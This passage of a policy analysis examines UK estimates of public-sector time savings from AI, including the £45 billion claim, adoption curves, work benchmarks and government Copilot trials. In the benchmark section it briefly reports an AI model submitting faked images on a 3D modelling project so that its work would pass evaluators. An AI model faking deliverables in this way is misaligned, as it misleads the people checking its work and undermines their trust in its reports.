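The press coverage was mocking, and the institute complained that it oversimplified the research. A spokesperson said in PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) that "we did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". The institute had written a rubric, refined it on about 200 tasks, and compared the output with expert assessments and published experiments before applying the rubric to the full list. It described this as training a version of ChatGPT "by prompting it", although prompting gives a model instructions without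 changing the model.

The reply describes the work fairly, but the checks were limited. They covered two hundred tasks, about 1% of the list, and the institute had used those same tasks to refine its rubric. Good agreement on them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on tasks set aside for a final test.

The full paper compares its estimates with real work once. GPT-4's ratings implied a time saving of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project management specialists, which the institute called very close to the results from a study of related tasks. Both are desk jobs centred on analysis and documents, so the match doesn't show whether the ratings are accurate for a school caretaker or a prison officer. If the study timed people only on tasks chosen to suit AI, the saving over a whole working week would probably be smaller than the study measured.

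The institute's broader defence was that a language model offers a kind of "wisdom of the crowd" because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. As with averaging several models' scores, this helps only if the mistakes in that writing differ enough to cancel out.

One of Card's criticisms would apply equally to human raters. The institute had said that relying on experts for each decision would make the work "intractable", and commentators seemed to assume that experts would have given sound answers. Card doubts this, because O*NET lists tasks without their context. One example is compiling data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports. Some form of AI probably helps with this already, and better tools would change how people do the task, so it is unclear what a time saving would refer to. Card also objects that the institute didn't publish enough detail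 for anyone to repeat the exercise. This problem is easier to fix, because the institute could publish the prompts and the 19,281 answers in a spreadsheet.

### The British government's £45 billion

Six months later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the government's own figure in its *State of digital government review* (2025). The review found "over £45 billion" a year of unrealised savings and productivity benefits from fully digitising public services. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the sum a "jackpot" (Dunton, 2025, *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*).

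The review also gives the £45 billion as 4–7% of public sector spending. If £45 billion is 4%, spending is about £1.1 trillion and 7% would be almost £80 billion. If £45 billion is 7%, spending is about £640 billion. A reader can't tell whether the range reflects uncertainty about the savings or different definitions of spending.

In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament in April 2025, a minister divided the total into three parts: £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online, and £6 billion from reducing fraud through digital checks. The sum, £46 billion, fits "over £45 billion". (Dunton's article gives £10 billion for fraud, which is the official figure for fraud and online services together.) The estimate therefore covers more than AI, and a department could gain part of even the £36 billion without AI, by abolishing a form or connecting two databases.

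By June 2025, the £45 billion figure had changed from a minimum to a maximum, without any published change in the analysis. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025) reproduces an answer that gives the benefits as "up to £45 billion".

A minister also used the figure in a way the government had warned against. In May 2025, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said the estimate was meant to highlight "the value at stake", not to guide particular organisations, and declined to divide it by department. Six months later, MPs pressed Ian Murray, the digital government minister, about the cost of a planned digital identity scheme (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Digital centre of Government*, 2025). One MP objected that the government would save nothing on right-to-work checks because employers already carry them out. Murray responded by citing "potentially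 £45 billion-worth of efficiency savings" across government, but an estimate for the entire public sector can't show that this scheme will save money.

### Scaling up from the civil service

The April answer described the method as detailed analysis of the civil service, scaled up to the wider public sector and supplemented with case studies. A minister also wrote to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the method that month. But Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* later reported that the methodology wasn't public. DSIT had suggested it would release a more accessible version and the model's code, without setting a date.

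Politico journalists used freedom of information requests to get the share of each grade's time that the analysis classed as routine. The share was 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, 48% for executive officers and zero for senior civil servants. Government Transformation gives 43% for senior executive officers and 23% for higher executive officers, but it may have swapped these figures, since higher executive officers are more junior.

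Routine work is a poor guide to what language models can do. Drafting a speech or summarising a long consultation isn't routine, yet a chatbot can speed up both. The Government Digital Service analysed job adverts and found that AI could free a median of 21% of the week in the highest-paid tenth of the posts it could partly automate. The zero for senior staff is therefore probably too low. The 62% could be too high, because some routine work involves handling paper, dealing with a person at a counter, or pressing keys in an old system that no AI tool can reach.

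The review describes an example of the last problem. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the information into several older systems. This work is routine and would be easy to automate if the systems could exchange data, so the saving depends on replacing or connecting them. DSIT estimates that 28% of central government's systems are outdated.

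An earlier official analysis, from 2023, found that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine and could be automated. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, noted that the analysis did not cover feasibility or cost (NAO, 2024). This analysis may have been the starting point for the £45 billion figure, but the published answers don't identify which analysis DSIT scaled up.

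Most of the £36 billion, whatever its source, depends on scaling up. The civil service's salary bill is about £20 billion, and a third of that is less than £7 billion. If the £36 billion consists of staff time, about £29 billion has to come from hospitals, schools, councils, police forces and other employers outside the civil service. Their work differs a great deal, so a share of routine tasks calculated for officials who process applications can't safely be applied to nurses. The case studies would have to be very good to correct for that.

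### Savings that no forecast included

Ministers expected a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion to be cashable but didn't say how much. According to the April answer, the programme would need substantial investment, and the government was still working out how much for the largest opportunities. A finance ministry needs both the cashable share and the programme's cost to estimate the effect on the budget. In an invented example, if half of the £45 billion were cashable and the programme cost £10 billion a year, the budget would improve by £12.5 billion a year.

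The Treasury seems to have treated the £45 billion figure with some caution. A peer asked whether the government had counted it in the Spring Statement of 2025 or in the forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister didn't answer directly and said such judgements were for the OBR. An MP then asked why the Spending Review of June 2025 had left the figure out. The Treasury didn't dispute the omission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). It called the figure a long-term estimate and pointed instead to a target for every department to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29.

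Even with every kind of efficiency included, the departmental plans total almost £14 billion a year, less than a third of the £45 billion. The £45 billion is a long-term estimate, so this doesn't refute it, but no official forecast supports a council or hospital planning its next budget around it.

In March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, sent a letter questioning the working behind an official claim that AI saves each user 26 minutes a day. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the number "curiously specific". He presumed that staff had reported the savings themselves and asked which tasks and people the analysis had left out. The letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), doesn't mention the £45 billion.

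Clifton-Brown then asked how saved time would benefit the public sector, and whether that benefit would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and new cyber-security staff. He also wanted a plan to deal with poor data, old systems and a lack of skills. In April 2025, 5.5% of civil servants had digital expertise, against a target of 10%. The permanent secretary of DSIT replied on 23 March, the deadline.

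The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher in *Rewiring the state* (2026), the report of its inquiry into digital government, published in June 2026. A summary on a parliamentary monitoring site, Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), lists four barriers to digital government: old systems, dependence on a few suppliers, reliance on foreign companies, and hype, with "unsupported £45bn productivity claims" as the example of hype. The committee found that the government had no detailed, measurable plan and recommended that every department publish its digital spending each year. The government's response was due by 20 July 2026.

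Following that recommendation would add the missing costs to the calculation. Even a roughly correct estimate of potential is unsupported if nobody outside the department can follow how it was made. On the published evidence, the £45 billion is best treated as a claim about how inefficient public services are, since it includes neither a date for achieving the savings nor the cost of doing so.

### Why a wage doesn't make an hour cashable

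The benefits office saved staff time worth £3.9 million, valued at the wage. The wage is a reasonable first estimate of what an extra hour of useful work is worth, because the office already pays that much for an hour. The office will spend £3.9 million less only if it pays for fewer hours of work.

The 195,000 hours amount to a little over four hours a week for each of 1,000 people, so no caseworker's whole job is freed up. The office can cut posts only if work can move from one person to another. Suppose that the caseworkers are in teams of ten, each handling a different kind of claim. Every team saves 1.18 posts and can lose one person, so the office can cut 100 posts instead of 118. If the same AI saves the same hours in an office with teams of eight, each team saves 0.945 of a post, and none can lose anyone without falling behind. Some staff might agree to work shorter weeks for less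 pay, but a manager can't count on that.

A backlog also uses up saved time. If the office is behind on its claims, it may use 40 of the 100 posts to catch up, which helps claimants but leaves the budget unchanged. Faster service can also attract more work. Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Politico that there is often "some kind of rebound effect", in which new demand takes up the time saved.

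The office then has to pay for the AI. DSIT's review describes a shift in technology spending from buying equipment towards subscriptions. Subscription fees continue every year and come out of the day-to-day budget, which also covers salaries. The office's accounts below use invented values for the remaining costs.

| Step | Posts | Money |
|---|---|---|
| All the saved time, valued at the wage | 118 | £3.9 million a year |
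| One post from each team of ten | 100 | £3.3 million a year |
| After 40 posts go to the backlog | 60 | £1.98 million a year |
| After £600,000 a year for licences and support | 60 | £1.38 million a year |
| First year, after £25,000 in redundancy pay for each post | 60 | A loss of £120,000 |

After the first year, the cashable saving is about 35% of the original £3.9 million. The calculation leaves out the employer's pension and national insurance contributions, which would increase the saving from each post cut, and training costs, which would worsen the first-year result. The office could avoid redundancy pay by waiting for people to resign or retire. With 8% of staff leaving each year, 60 posts would fall vacant within about nine months, though not necessarily in the teams that could spare them.

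Saved hours are easier to turn into money when they come from contractors than from permanent employees. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* lists lower spending on contractors among the benefits that officials can claim, and DSIT found that the average contractor in central government costs three times as much a year as the average civil servant. If an AI tool lets a department end a contract early or not renew it, the department saves money without redundancy pay. The same is true if it reduces the use of agency staff or paid overtime. A forecast that separated these hours from permanent employees' regular hours would be a much better guide to cash savings than one that valued all hours at the average wage.

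Ministers can also cut the budget first. The Institute for Government welcomes the present government's decision to set targets for administrative budgets instead of staff numbers, an approach it calls "pounds not people". This leaves managers free to cut contractors, posts or something else. It guarantees that the money is saved, but not that AI frees enough hours to match. If the benefits office lost 11.8% of its budget and AI saved only 4% of its time, managers would have to find the rest elsewhere, perhaps by letting claims wait longer, and the accounts would still show the full saving.

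To tell the two apart, the office would need to know what it cost to decide a claim before and after it started using AI. Few departments have such figures. A Public Accounts Committee report from December 2025, summarised by Beyond the Vote (2025), found that departments have neither the obligation nor the incentive to collect cost data detailed enough to improve the productivity of individual services.

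## Allowing for better AI and slow adoption

The benefits office's estimated saving of 195,000 hours isn't tied to a particular year, although two of the assumptions behind it change over time. Exposed time rises as AI improves and as the office buys software that uses it. Adoption also rises, but separately and usually later. An analyst who scores tasks by what today's AI can do and assumes that everyone uses it can therefore both underestimate future capability and overestimate use.

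Suppose caseworkers have only a chatbot in 2026, also have a program for reading claims by 2028, and have another for deciding them by 2030. AI still halves the time exposed tasks take, and checking still uses up a quarter of the time saved. The dates and adoption rates are invented.

| Year | Exposed time | Adoption rate | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 7% | 13,000 |
| 2028 | 60% | 25% | 93,000 |
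| 2030 | 75% | 55% | 255,000 |
| 2032 | 75% | 73% | 339,000 |

An analyst who assumed full adoption and kept exposed time at its 2026 level would estimate a saving of 186,000 hours. That is 14 times the saving in 2026 and a little over half the saving in 2032. Around the end of 2029, the two errors would cancel out and the estimate would look accurate.

Many researchers still use exposure scores based on what AI could do in 2023. Lund and colleagues find that current models score about 26% higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. An analyst can't raise the old exposure scores by 26%, because the index has an arbitrary scale, like a chess rating. Task lists have changed too, as the US Department of Labor has added, dropped and re-rated O\*NET tasks in its quarterly updates since 2023.

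Researchers can rescore occupations at each stage of AI capability, as Dominski and Lee do. They can also give AI real work and check whether the result is good enough, instead of relying on a rater's guess.

### Giving AI whole projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step jobs by itself) receives the written brief and the files it needs. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if a majority think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

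| Date | Best AI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest result, about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who relied on the best score could therefore be wrong by a factor of two if the department's contract was for a different model.

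Better models explain only part of the increase. *AI打工大排行*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), describes the set-up behind the July result. A second agent played a demanding client, opened the finished files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models up to $50. The median project had cost $200 when a person did it, so an agent that spent the full $150 would save only $50.

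The index's developers also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model. Similarly, when language models score task descriptions, their rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves.

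An automation rate is stricter than an exposure score. If AI does nine-tenths of a project and a person has to finish it, the project counts as a failure even though the person has saved a lot of time. On the other hand, the rate leaves out the time someone needs to find out whether the work is acceptable. If staff discard every failed attempt and start again, the saving is:

**net time saved per task = p × T − K**

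Here p is the share of attempts that are good enough, T is the time the task takes by hand and K is the time it takes to check an attempt. Suppose a letter takes 20 minutes to write and 5 minutes to check. If the index's rates applied to letters, the office would have lost 4.5 minutes a letter with the AI of October 2025 and 1.8 minutes with that of July 2026. By November 2026 it would have saved 3.3 minutes. The AI improved throughout, but using it would have saved time only once more than a quarter of its letters were good enough. Staff would have been right to ignore it before then, so it would have been a mistake for a forecaster to treat their low usage as a permanent attitude.

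### Office work and government jobs

The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video, audio and architecture work, which few public employees do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to office work. It draws on 44 occupations in nine sectors for its tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties.

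Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results in autumn 2025 with 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The older GPT-4o scored 12.4%. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December.

These scores are far above the 2.5% that the best agent achieved on freelance projects in the same autumn. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval covers work common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration, whereas their own index requires an agent to complete a whole project. A ministry's letters and briefings more closely resemble the tasks in GDPval, but a ministry that wants AI to handle a case from application to payment should expect results closer to 2.5%.

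Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on the government tasks in GDPval, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Those tasks cover only five occupations: recreation workers, compliance officers, social workers, administrative services managers, and supervisors of police and detectives. None of these jobs consists mainly of processing applications, so the result is weak evidence about a benefits office or a passport office.

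Newer models don't always do better. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of GDPval. On the usual scale for such ratings, the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45, so it may have stopped too early. But on a separate test of reasoning over professional documents, which resembles reading the evidence in a claim, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts, up from 27%.

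Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two scored 65% on average. Partly finished work earns credit, so this doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the tasks. None of the six models in a later round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Hong and her co-authors say that ordinary tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their AI for the test.

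### What the tests leave out of public work

Mazeika and colleagues could use only work that freelancers were willing and authorised to share, which rules out files like a child protection record or a tax investigation. They also made sure that each brief and its files contained everything the job required, whereas a caseworker often has to notice that a payslip is missing and persuade a worried claimant to send it. The index excludes projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at such work.

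Public decisions also have to meet a different standard from freelance work. A freelance client can accept a good design without knowing how the designer arrived at it, but when a claimant appeals the loss of a benefit, the department has to show that it applied the law to the evidence. An AI decision may not meet that standard even if it looks as good as an official's.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, try to allow for some of this by reducing a task's score by 25% if it involves negotiation, counselling or similar contact, and by 30% if someone is legally accountable for it. A task with both features keeps just over half of its score. Keywords in the task description trigger these reductions, so they can be missed if the description uses different words.

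The discounts are probably too small for government. Judges are still among the most exposed occupations in Gupta and Kumar's projections for 2030. Legal accountability can make a task slower to automate, but if the law reserves a decision for a judge, AI can't take that decision, however capable it becomes. It may still help the judge with reading and drafting. Forecasts of hours should therefore separate the reserved decision from the preparation for it.

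### The S-shaped adoption curve

New tools usually start with a few enthusiasts. Use then grows faster as colleagues copy them and managers remove obstacles, and slows again when most of the people who are likely to use the tool already do. A common formula for this S-shaped, or logistic, curve is:

**a = L / (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))**

Here, a is the adoption rate in year t, L is the ceiling, m is the year in which adoption reaches half of the ceiling, and k sets how fast adoption rises. For the benefits office, L is 80%, m is 2029 and k is 0.8, which gives adoption rates of 7%, 13%, 25%, 40%, 55%, 67% and 73% for the years 2026 to 2032.

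If the midpoint moves from 2029 to 2031, adoption in 2030 falls from 55% to 25%, and the saving that year falls from 255,000 hours to about 116,000. By 2036 the two adoption curves are only about one percentage point apart. A finance ministry's savings forecast for 2030 therefore depends mainly on the midpoint date, while a forecast for the late 2030s depends mainly on the ceiling.

Early data can't determine either one. The first two adoption rates, 7% and 13%, also fit a curve that levels off at 30% and reaches only 28% in 2030. An analyst with two years of records would have no statistical reason to prefer either curve, and would have to ask why the remaining staff weren't using the tool.

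Gupta and Kumar multiply exposure by a curve of this kind for five American city regions. With their values, adoption of AI agents in 2026 is about 75% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 41% in New York. Adoption takes about five years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in the Bay Area, and about nine in New York. They considered speeds as low as 0.25, from the consultancy McKinsey, and as high as 2.1, from the research company Gartner. The same rise would take about 18 years at the lowest speed and about two years at the highest.

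The local values are based on evidence such as patents and venture capital, which helps little in forecasting for a tax office in the same city. Using one curve for every task is also a simplification, and the benefits office example does the same. A program for reading claims that arrives in 2028 would start near the bottom of its own curve, so the savings in the table are probably too high for the years just after each purchase.

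### How many public employees use AI

*Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest surveys of public employees about generative AI, from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. It covered 938 people in British health, education, social care and emergency services. Their answers show how much the estimated rate of use depends on what counts as use.

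| Measure | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Aware of generative AI use in their area of work | 45% |
| Use generative AI themselves | 22% |
| Use it daily or weekly | About 13% |
| Use AI that supports decisions, such as triage systems | 10% |
| Use AI that processes images or sound | 9% |

The 13% follows from the finding that almost 60% of users were daily or weekly users. The last two rows come closest to AI built into a service, because employers normally buy and install such systems. Use of generative AI ranged from 36% in universities to 11% in social care. A survey of Canada's federal public service from about the same time found that 11.2% had used generative AI for work.

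These figures date from early in AI adoption, so a forecast shouldn't treat them as current levels. Henseke and colleagues' British data show that AI use was rising quickly at the time. Bright and colleagues also recruited people through a paid online platform, whose members probably use new technology more than their coworkers do.

Even a recent figure for the share of people who use AI would need converting into an adoption rate. If the 13% who use AI at least weekly do so for a third of their suitable work, the adoption rate is about 4%. An analyst who put 22% into the formula would then overstate the saving fivefold.

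NHS staff in the same survey thought that AI could reduce the share of their time spent on bureaucracy from almost 50% to under 30%, saving about a day a week. Yet only 17% of them were using generative AI.

### What slows government down

Old computer systems, like those behind Pension Credit, are the best-documented obstacle to adopting AI in Britain. To replace one, a department has to hold a competition between suppliers, and the winner's engineers may need security clearance before they can see the data. The department also has to confirm that it is allowed to use the data for this purpose and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

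Work to remove these obstacles is late. In May 2026, DSIT revised most of the dates for the recommendations in the Public Accounts Committee's report on AI in government, according to the department's update to the committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

| Work | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what old systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Tracking the money for repairing or replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
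| Improving the ways departments buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Putting digital skills into departments' leadership | June 2026 | December 2026 |

DSIT blamed the first delay on the time it took to find enough resources. The first two items concern measurement and oversight, so completing them wouldn't replace any systems. Part of the aim is to stop departments from spending money meant for critical systems on other things.

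In the benefits office, adoption rises by about 15 percentage points a year around the midpoint of the curve. A nine-month delay at that stage would lower adoption by 11 or 12 points while the curve remains steep. A delay near the beginning affects fewer hours at first, but it postpones all later adoption.

Procurement has made more progress. The government's purchasing system for AI now gives departments access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms. That widens the choice, but the number of approved suppliers doesn't show how many contracts departments have signed or how long each took.

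Unclear responsibility can also discourage staff from using AI tools they already have. In the 2023 survey, only 32% of public employees said their workplace had clear guidance on generative AI, and 53% of users understood who was accountable for its output. A cautious nurse or social worker might reasonably avoid using AI for anything that affects a patient or a child, which would limit adoption in the tasks that take up much of their time.

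### Tools that spread without an IT project

Bright and colleagues give the best reason to expect faster adoption. Anyone with an internet connection can start using a chatbot without waiting for a ministry to buy and install a system. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, generative AI had more users than older kinds of AI in every profession they surveyed except the emergency services. Most of the generative AI users said they used ChatGPT, a consumer product.

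This argument is strong for work that needs no internal data. In the benefits office, a chatbot can help with letters and meetings, which take up 30% of the year's working hours. Reading and deciding claims takes up another 45% and requires access to the office's files. If adoption in 2030 were 70% for the first group and 15% for the second, the office would save about 172,000 hours, a third less than if adoption were 55% for both. A forecast could therefore be right about the rapid spread of chatbots and still overestimate the total hours saved.

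Better AI may make old systems less of an obstacle. An agent that can operate a computer's screen could copy data between two unconnected programs, as caseworkers do now, so a department wouldn't have to replace either program. Agents were poor at this in October 2025. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 0.8% of projects when it controlled a computer through the screen and 1.7% when it typed commands. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows. A department would still have to let the agent into its network and take responsibility for what it did, so security and legal accountability could delay adoption even after the technical problem is solved.

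Unofficial use also makes official savings harder to measure. If caseworkers already use their own chatbots for 10% of their letters and an approved tool raises that to 60%, the tool adds only 50 percentage points. A department that assumes no earlier use would credit the tool with time that staff were already saving.

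## Checking time savings in government trials

Since 2024, several governments have given staff an AI assistant for a few months to find out how much time it saved. Most chose Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other programs that officials already use. A trial should be a good test of the formula for hours saved, because its result reflects the combined effect of adoption, faster work and time spent checking the AI's output. But most government trials relied on staff's own estimates of the time they had saved. The few studies that used logs, stopwatches or random assignment had more mixed results.

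### Where the 26 minutes came from

The claim that AI saves each user 26 minutes a day, which the Public Accounts Committee questioned in March 2026, comes from a trial across the British government. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 12 organisations gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 users answered a survey. They chose a band for the time Copilot saved them on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts converted each answer to the midpoint of its band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

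As a share of a 7.4-hour working day, which is 444 minutes, the result is:

**26 ÷ 444 = 5.9%**

Saving 26 minutes a day over about 222 working days adds up to 13 working days, or more than two and a half working weeks. The UK government announced this as nearly two weeks a year, apparently because it treated the 13 working days as calendar days.

The bands had no option for time lost, so an official who spent 20 minutes repairing a bad draft had to choose the same band as one who had saved nothing. This probably inflates the average only slightly. If 7% of respondents had each lost 15 minutes a day, the average would fall by about a minute. Counting every saving of over an hour as exactly 60 minutes biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

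The choice of who to average over matters much more. Usage data showed that about 80% of licence holders had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, whereas only 2% of survey respondents said they never used it. Keen users were evidently more likely to answer. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average for all licence holders is:

**26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000 = 9 minutes a day**

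That is about 2% of the working day. The assumption is too harsh, since many of the others did use Copilot. If every active licence holder saved as much as the respondents who used it, the average would be about 21 minutes, or just under 5%. That is too generous, because someone who tried Copilot once in a month counts as active. The average for everyone with a licence is therefore between 9 and 21 minutes, if people estimated their own savings accurately.

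Reported savings varied little by grade. Staff from senior executive officer to Grade 6, just below the senior civil service, reported saving an average of more than 29 minutes. This is at odds with the £45 billion estimate's focus on the routine work of junior staff, although only 14 administrative assistants, the most junior grade, answered the survey.

### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions tried to improve on this in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) by also surveying people without Copilot. It gave out 3,549 licences between October 2024 and March 2025, all to head-office staff. Jobcentre staff and other frontline workers got none, so the results don't apply to people like the caseworkers in the benefits office example. In February, 1,716 users completed a survey, and in March, 2,535 non-users did too. The department had sampled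 the non-users to match the users' grades and business areas.

Non-users can't report what Copilot saved them. The evaluation therefore compared how much time each group said it spent per day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails, searching for information and scheduling meetings. Respondents again chose from bands, and this time the analysts used the bottom of each band instead of the midpoint. They then fitted an equation of this general form:

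**time spent = constant + b × (1 if the person has Copilot, 0 if not) + adjustments for other differences**

If b is −10, Copilot users spend ten minutes less than otherwise similar non-users. The estimate depends heavily on which differences between the two groups the equation adjusts for.

| Differences adjusted for | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 minutes |
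| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 minutes |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 minutes |

The Department for Work and Pensions suggests the jump occurs because people who are keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. They might spend longer polishing an email, for example. The simple comparison would then hide part of the saving. The department had decided before collecting any data to rely on the fullest set of adjustments, so it didn't pick the largest result afterwards.

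The adjustment for interest is still fragile. Users reported how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot only after months of using it, and a good experience may have coloured their memory. The two groups also differed more in interest than in any other characteristic. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, on a first-come, first-served basis, so the groups may also have differed in ways that the survey didn't measure and that no statistical adjustment can correct for.

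The department also did not survey anyone before the trial. If the people who got Copilot already wrote fewer emails than their colleagues, the comparison would count the difference as a saving. Some of the detailed results suggest this happened. Users appeared to save 19 minutes on scheduling meetings and 15 on data analysis and coding, but only 9 on transcribing or summarising meetings. Yet the users the researchers interviewed often relied on Copilot for meeting notes and seldom used it for data analysis.

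Another problem is that the headline figure of 19 minutes a day is the average estimated saving across the eight tasks, not the total. The estimates for individual tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and add up to 155 minutes, or 35% of a working day. When the survey asked users directly how much time they saved, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. These answers average about 37 minutes by the method used in the cross-government trial, far less than 155.

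The eight tasks overlap, so an official who finds a report, summarises it and emails the summary may count the same minutes more than once. Whatever the reason, the survey answers can't be reliable measures of minutes spent. They are reasonable evidence that Copilot users reported spending less time on routine tasks than non-users, but weak evidence of how much time Copilot saved.

### Diaries and observed tasks

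The Department for Business and Trade, which also took part in the cross-government trial, collected more detail from fewer people. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff, according to its report *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For one week, users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department analysed 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. The response rate was 32%.

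Diary participants also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot, which the larger surveys did not cover. If they hadn't used the output, or wouldn't otherwise have done the task, the department counted the time spent as a loss. If someone spent half an hour generating an image and then discarded it, the department counted half an hour lost, however long drawing it by hand would have taken.

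| Task | Average hours saved, as first reported | After counting unused output and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives about 55 minutes saved per person per day before the corrections and roughly 25 minutes after them. The corrections are strict, since an extra set of slides may have been worth making, but they show how far a gross time saving can exceed a net one. The corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both figures rest on users' guesses about how long the work would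 have taken without Copilot, and both come from the minority who responded. If the other licence holders saved nothing, the diary figure falls to about 8 minutes.

Microsoft's usage data offer a rough check on these savings. On a typical working day, about 30% of licence holders used Copilot. The average was 72 recorded actions per person over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much time, but rewording an email to make it more polite won't.

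The department then watched 11 people do short test tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst who didn't know which was which scored the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
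| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users were more than three times as fast on the two reports, and more accurate. They were slower and less accurate with the spreadsheet, although the diaries had shown time savings on data analysis. The spreadsheet and slide results compare three people with three others, and the rest compare three with two, so one unusually good Excel user could have changed the spreadsheet result.

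The Department for Business and Trade concluded that self-report bias had only small effects, because the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries. A sample of eleven people is too small to establish that, and the two sets of results don't agree closely. The diaries recorded a saving of 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, on an email, whereas the observed difference was 13 seconds.

The Department for Work and Pensions says this evaluation had no formal comparison or control group, while the business department refers repeatedly to its "control group". That group was made up of non-users whom Copilot users had named as colleagues doing similar jobs. Six gave their views, five in a focus group and one by email, and five did the observed tasks. None of them kept a diary, so the main estimates of time savings and satisfaction have no comparison group. Both descriptions are accurate, but the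 term "control group" alone would lead readers to expect a much stronger study.

The business department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and the six non-users hadn't noticed any improvement in their colleagues' output. But the department had collected little data on productivity because it wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, so these findings don't show that Copilot doesn't work.

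### An hour a day in Australia

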